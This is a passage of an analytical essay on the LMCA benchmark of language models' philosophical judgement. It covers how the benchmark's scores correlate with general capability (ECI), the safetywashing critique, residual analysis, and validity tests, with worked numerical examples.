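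More generous ratings could also explain the higher loss. The curator's description includes giving every visitor the same welcome, so a model trained on it might have started rating bad critiques more generously. Calculating the ranking error from Dhoot and colleagues' existing ratings would check this.

The smaller model's GPQA score also needs caution. It rose by about 16 percentage points, to 28%, while judgement stayed the same, but guessing would be expected to score 25%, and the score also rose in all three controls. The researchers counted unreadable answers as wrong, and their GPQA prompt, unlike the one for MMLU-Redux, contained no worked examples of the answer format. The training probably made the model better at giving an answer in the required form, since it contained nothing that would teach graduate-level science.

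### Training a model to judge

None of these changes was meant to improve judgement. Cooper and colleagues (2025) mention earlier work on training models to write critiques, such as *Critique fine-tuning* (2025), but note that it concentrates on fields with uncontroversial answers, such as programming. Models could improve in those fields by getting better at finding errors that a computer can check.

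*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes a more direct attempt, in which researchers trained Qwen 3.6-27B on LMCA's expert ratings. They split the data into training and test sets in five ways and went through each training set three times. Because the expert ratings are uncertain, they penalised the model much less for ratings close to the expert's than for distant ones.

This kind of training could show whether judgement can improve separately, provided that researchers also run general benchmarks before and after it. The test critiques should attack positions that the model did not see in training, and an expert other than Emery Cooper should have rated them, so that the model can't gain just by learning her habits. Qwen has plenty of room to improve, since its error before training was twice that of Opus 4.8. If training on ratings closed half of that gap while Qwen's mathematics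 and coding scores stayed the same, it would be much stronger evidence that the scores can move separately than the curator result, where the worse score could come from shorter answers or more lenient ratings.

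## What a high correlation says about reasoning and general skill

Across 33 models released up to August 2025, the ranking by LMCA score nearly matches the ranking by ECI, with a rank correlation of 0.85. Release dates explain little of this agreement. But the correlation only measures how well the two rankings agree for this sample of models, and quite different causes could produce the same agreement.

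### Two abilities that look like one

Suppose six models receive separate training in mathematics and in judging arguments. Each unit of mathematics training adds 10 points to a model's mathematics score, and each unit of argument training adds 8 points to its judgement score. Neither kind of training affects the other score.

| Model | Mathematics training | Argument training | Mathematics score | Judgement score |
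|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 20 | 24 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 30 | 16 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 40 | 32 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 50 | 40 |
| F | 6 | 6 | 60 | 48 |

Only models B and C swap ranks between the two scores, so Spearman's rho is 1 − (6 × 2)/(6 × 35), or 0.94. The two abilities are unrelated, except that the models with more spent on one also had more spent on the other. Comparing models released in the same week doesn't remove this effect, because the six could be one company's whole range, from its smallest model to its flagship.

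Readers can also mistake two noisy tests of a single ability for tests of different abilities. If noise limits each test's correlation with the ability to 0.77, the two tests will correlate with each other at only about 0.6.

A seventh model, with the same argument training as F but 50% more mathematics training, could show whether the two scores reflect one ability or two. If the abilities are separate, its mathematics score would rise to 90 and its judgement score would stay at 48. If one ability produces both scores, both would rise.

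### The deep and contingent accounts

Epoch AI calls the two possibilities the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, a single ability governs how well models do on seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is increase it. In the contingent world, models can have many separate abilities, and a developer must improve each one separately. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, because even in the contingent world, customers want models that can do many things and developers work on each ability to meet that demand.

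The early history of large language models supports the deep account. Developers trained them to predict the next word of mostly uncurated web text, and the models overtook specialised systems on one language task after another. LMCA may be a similar case. Companies had little commercial reason in 2025 to train models to grade objections to moral theories, yet models with a higher ECI generally graded them better.

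AlphaGo is the classic example for the contingent account, since it was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. More recently, developers have invested heavily in specialised data, including practice environments for particular industries, and much of that spending would be unnecessary if improvement at one task spread freely to others. Epoch AI considers this stronger evidence than Claudiness, the pattern in which Claude models do unusually well on practical computer tasks, but adds that training in such environments might still generalise very well.

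Psychologists have argued about a similar question for more than a century, and some of their theories fall between the two accounts. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the statistical tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others, from psychological g, a single capacity that would explain this tendency. The tendency is robust, and general factors from independently built test batteries correlate above 0.95, but this doesn't establish that a single capacity exists.

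According to Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory, from 1916, tests correlate because each draws on many small abilities and the tests share some of them. If two tests each depend equally on 80 independent abilities and have 60 of them in common, their correlation is 60/80, or 0.75, without any general ability. According to another theory, mutualism, tests correlate because abilities help one another develop, as reading well helps someone learn both history and mathematics.

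Rating a critique and repairing a program could draw on overlapping skills, as in Thomson's account. Both require a model to read closely, follow detailed instructions, and keep track of what is and isn't claimed in a long text. A better model would then score higher on LMCA because of these shared skills, until its remaining mistakes involved skills that coding doesn't require.

The LMCA evidence suggests the answer may differ between stages of training. The close agreement between LMCA scores and the ECI fits a deep account of pretraining. But thinking, which companies probably train mainly on checkable problems, made almost no difference to LMCA scores. If the stages do differ in this way, judgement will keep following general capability only while capability grows from sources that also improve judgement. This reading is tentative because companies don't publish enough about their training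 for anyone to check it.

### Can LMCA decide between them?

Epoch AI suggests testing the two accounts with an uncontaminated benchmark that measures something unusual. If developers had never trained for the task, a high correlation with general capability would favour the deep account. Epoch AI also mentions two difficulties. Outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model. Benchmarks on which the top models do badly probably attract more attention, so the well-known ones are not a fair sample.

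LMCA is less exposed to contamination than most benchmarks, because its dataset isn't public and the 2025 ranking covers only models released before the paper.

The claim that the task is unusual is harder to defend. Training text is full of philosophy and debate, and grading a text against a written standard is a familiar task for some models. For example, Constitutional AI, an earlier training method that Dhoot and colleagues build on, uses written principles and AI feedback to shape a model's behaviour.

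The 2025 result is therefore modest evidence for the deep account. Later LMCA scores will be weaker evidence, because Cooper and colleagues built the index to help improve this kind of reasoning and now invite researchers to request the dataset. A company that trained specifically for LMCA could produce a high correlation even in a contingent world.

### The charge of safetywashing

A high correlation with capability can be a reason to criticize a benchmark meant to help reduce risk. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated whether benchmarks described as measures of safety mostly measure capability. The title refers to presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

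They collected scores for 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and used the first principal component, which captured 70.8% of the variance, as a capability score. They then ran safety benchmarks on the same models, turned the scores so that higher always meant safer, and calculated Spearman's rho between each benchmark and the capability score:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
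|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, in research on supervising stronger AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | Winning people's votes against other models | 0.62 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoiding social bias | −0.37 |
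| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventures | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

For 21 of the models, Ren and colleagues also had figures or estimates for training compute, and most correlations with compute were similar. All of these numbers are now dated, because the strongest models in the study were of the same generation as Llama 3 70B. More recent studies have had mixed results on whether sycophancy rises with capability.

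Ren and colleagues point out a possible difference between tests of what models know and tests of how they act. Scores on ETHICS, which asks models to recognise moral considerations, track capability closely, while scores on the behavioural tests do not. LMCA also asks for recognition, and its correlation of 0.85 with the ECI is close to the figure for ETHICS. However, Ren and colleagues warn against relying on such a distinction without measuring.

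The study gives two comparisons to show what counts as high. The mathematics scores of the SAT and ACT, two American admissions tests designed to measure similar things, have a correlation of 0.815. The capability benchmarks in the study have an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. Both comparisons are between single tests, but the table compares a single test with a combination of twelve. If twelve benchmarks all had correlations of 0.675 with one another, each would have a correlation of about 0.80 with the average of the other eleven. By that standard, ETHICS, TruthfulQA, MT-Bench and LMCA behave like ordinary capability benchmarks.

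Ren and colleagues mainly argue that such a benchmark can't show separate progress on safety, because a developer can raise the score just by training a larger model. They warn against the jangle fallacy, the mistake of assuming that two things differ because they have different names. They add that if a property improves as models grow, safety researchers may do more good by working on problems that growth won't solve.

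An obvious remedy is to compare safety methods only on the same model. Ren and colleagues doubt that this rule would last once a benchmark became popular. Early research on robustness to corrupted inputs used measures that controlled for capability, but later work moved away from them.

They would rather build the control into the score, and use calibration as their example. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% confident. The Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and the truth, mixes calibration with accuracy. If c is a model's confidence and p is how often it is right at that confidence, the score is the average of

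(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the calibration error. A model that assigns 90% confidence to its answers and is right 90% of the time has no calibration error and a Brier score of 0.09. A model that assigns 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is just as well calibrated but has a much worse Brier score of 0.24. On MMLU, Brier scores correlated with accuracy at 0.955, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

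LMCA's public score has no such split. To remove some of the effect of reading ability, one could ask a model to restate each critique and count only its ratings of the critiques it restated correctly. But stronger models would then be scored on a harder set of critiques, so the comparison would need a further correction.

### Why measure an ability that depends on general skill?

The safetywashing argument works well against a company that presents a higher LMCA score as progress on safety, but it is a much weaker reason not to measure judgement. Someone who wants to give conceptual work to a model needs to know whether the model is good enough, and they can't learn that from its ECI alone. For example, they can't infer from an ECI of 160 how well a model judges philosophical arguments until someone has compared the ratings of such models with those of experts.

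Ren and colleagues accept part of this. They say benchmarks also provide diagnostic information that can guide policy, and that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good. The conference version of *Safetywashing* recommends only that safety research prioritise metrics not highly correlated with scale.

A correlation also doesn't measure how early AI can help relative to when dangerous capabilities arrive, which is Cooper and colleagues' main concern. If judgement followed the ECI perfectly, rho would be 1 whether models reached expert level at an ECI of 160 or 180. At 14 ECI points a year, those two levels are about 17 months apart.

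A correlation among models with ordinary training also doesn't show how different training would affect their scores. Similarly, pupils who are good at mathematics are often good at French, but extra French lessons mainly improve their French.

The criticism still applies to the goal of improving judgement selectively. A developer who claims to have done this has to show that judgement improved more than the gain in general capability would explain.

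### Residuals

A residual is the gap between a model's actual judgement score and the score its ECI predicts. It is the model's distance above or below Epoch AI's logistic curve for the benchmark.

The 2025 ranking allows a rough version with a straight line. For the nine models in the first comparison with the ECI, the best fit is

expected ranking error = 0.111 − 0.0024 × (ECI − 141)

Because lower errors are better, the residuals below are the expected error minus the actual one, so a positive residual means a better judge than expected:

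| Model | ECI | Expected error | Actual error | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 0.089 | 0.080 | +0.009 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 145.8 | 0.099 | 0.115 | −0.016 |
| o1 | 142.7 | 0.107 | 0.122 | −0.015 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 134.3 | 0.127 | 0.103 | +0.024 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 129.1 | 0.139 | 0.146 | −0.007 |

Most of these gaps could be noise. Epoch AI gives o1 a 90% interval of 140.9 to 143.7, so its expected error could be anywhere from about 0.104 to 0.111, and its actual error has a margin of ±0.021. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gap is less likely to be noise, because it is larger than the model's margin of ±0.017 and grows to 0.029 if the line is fitted to the other eight models. But it is the largest of the nine gaps, and the largest is usually partly due to chance.

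Residuals are much noisier than the scores they come from. With a correlation of 0.85, the ECI explains about 72% of the variance in ranking errors and leaves 28% unexplained. Noise in LMCA may make up as much as 14% of the total variance. So up to half of what looks like a special talent or weakness could be noise, even if the ECI had no error.

### Do the residuals agree with other tests?

If a positive residual reflects a talent for judging arguments, the model should also do better than expected on other tests of judging arguments, with less of an advantage in mathematics or coding. Psychologists call agreement with other measures of the same ability convergent validity, and weaker agreement with measures of different abilities discriminant validity. Both are evidence of construct validity, which Kearns describes as whether a measurement accurately reflects what it is supposed to measure.

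Raw correlations are a poor guide because general capability raises all of them. In this invented example, LMCA agrees equally well with a test of judging debates and a test of mathematics until a partial correlation removes the ECI:

| Tests | Raw correlation | Correlations with the ECI | Correlation after removing the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA and debate judging | 0.80 | 0.85 and 0.80 | 0.38 |
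| LMCA and mathematics | 0.80 | 0.85 and 0.90 | 0.15 |

A difference like this would suggest that LMCA measures something specific to arguments. The calculation needs a version of the ECI that excludes both tests being compared, because controlling for an index that includes them lowers the correlation that remains between them.

Wang and colleagues made comparisons of this kind in their audit of safety tests for AI agents. After they removed the effect of general knowledge, the test of harmful tasks still agreed with a separate jailbreak test, which is convergent evidence. They also compared three safety tests with models' success rates on ordinary customer-service tasks, where they expected no special agreement. General knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 with success on those tasks. After they removed its effect, none of the safety tests had a correlation with success stronger than 0.23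 in either direction.

That result is less reassuring than it seems, because with 19 models the audit had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the correlation was about 0.62 or higher. By the same calculation, 33 models are enough to detect a correlation of about 0.48, and detecting the 0.38 in the invented example would take about 53 models.

No published study seems to have made this comparison for LMCA. o3 did well on LMCA but ranked debate speeches poorly, which is weak evidence against convergence. A proper test would need many models scored on both benchmarks.

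Cooper and colleagues mention several datasets that might serve:

- DebateBench has whole speeches from competitive debates, with ratings by debate judges. It is probably the closest match, although 18 LMCA positions come from it and would have to be left out.
- VivesDebate also has jury ratings, but all its debates are about surrogacy, and the English text is a machine translation from Catalan.
- Law school admission questions ask which claim an argument assumes, or which fact would refute it. They test something like LMCA's centrality dimension and have an answer key, but their topics are mostly unsuitable.

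*ArgBench* (2026) covers both argument quality and argument reasoning, but its results show that token limits could distort such a comparison. When Qwen3-32B had to reason step by step, it used up its token budget without giving an answer on 76% of the argument-quality items. A low correlation with LMCA could then have little to do with judgement.

The easiest check would use ACCoRD, the consistency test in the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which covers the same models as LMCA and isn't part of the ECI. Consistency and judging arguments are different abilities, so it is reasonable to expect only a modest correlation between them, but it should be higher than the correlation with mathematics.

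Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a better judge of arguments than its ECI suggests, and it also comes first in Epoch AI's list of the models with the most Claudiness. Its extra skill as a judge could come from a broader quality of Anthropic's models that also helps with practical computer tasks, which is why the discriminant half of the test matters.

### Do the residuals predict useful work?

Even if the residuals correlate with other tests, they might not help predict how well a model does real conceptual work, such as finding the flaw in a plan for controlling advanced AI. A test has incremental validity if adding it to existing measures improves predictions of something that matters.

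Suppose experts grade such work by many models, and the grades have a correlation of b with the ECI and a with LMCA. If LMCA and the ECI have a correlation of r, the two together explain this share of the variance in grades:

(a² + b² − 2abr) / (1 − r²)

With b = 0.80 and r = 0.85, the results are:

| LMCA's correlation with the grades | Explained by the ECI alone | Explained by the ECI and LMCA |
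|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | 64% | 64% |
| 0.80 | 64% | 69% |
| 0.90 | 64% | 81% |

In the first row, LMCA correlates fairly well with the quality of the work (0.68), but it adds no information beyond the ECI, because its correlation with the ECI would produce the same figure (0.80 × 0.85). So even if models with high LMCA scores do better conceptual work, that doesn't show that LMCA adds anything to the ECI.

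Cooper and colleagues hope to expand the index to include LMCA's measure of how well models write critiques. This measure would be a convenient substitute for real work, but it is not independent enough of the test it would be used to check, because the model that grades the critiques relies on the same experts' ratings. A stronger study would give many models the same open problems and have different experts grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

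### What the possible results would mean for selective improvement

If LMCA residuals agreed with other argument tests and predicted the quality of real work, developers would have a specific ability to aim for. They could look at what models with high residuals have in common, and choose models for conceptual work by LMCA score as well as by ECI.

If the residuals correlated with other tests but did not predict real work, that would suggest that rating arguments is a narrow skill. Training for it would then raise LMCA scores without making models much more helpful. The limiting factor might instead be coming up with good arguments or knowing which questions to ask.

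The residuals might also not correlate with any other measure, in which case LMCA would mostly measure general capability, plus noise and the habits of its main rater. It could still show when models reach expert level, but the ECI would be nearly as good for choosing between models. Even then, it might be possible to selectively improve how well models judge arguments, because the residuals only reflect differences among existing models, and perhaps no company has tried.

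If the deep account were entirely true, any training that improved judgement would also improve everything else, including dangerous capabilities. Developers could get help earlier only by making better use of the judgement models already have, for instance through prompting. If the contingent account were true, developers could improve judgement separately, but it would fall behind if nobody funded that work.

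A training experiment can measure the selective part of an improvement directly. If training on expert ratings lowered a model's ranking error by 0.020 and raised its ECI by 2 points, the line fitted to the nine models would predict a fall of about 0.005 from the ECI gain, and the other 0.015 would be selective. That is smaller than the usual margin of ±0.02 for a single model's ranking error, so the experiment would need to compare the model before and after training on the same critiques, and probably on more of them than the 2025 ranking used.
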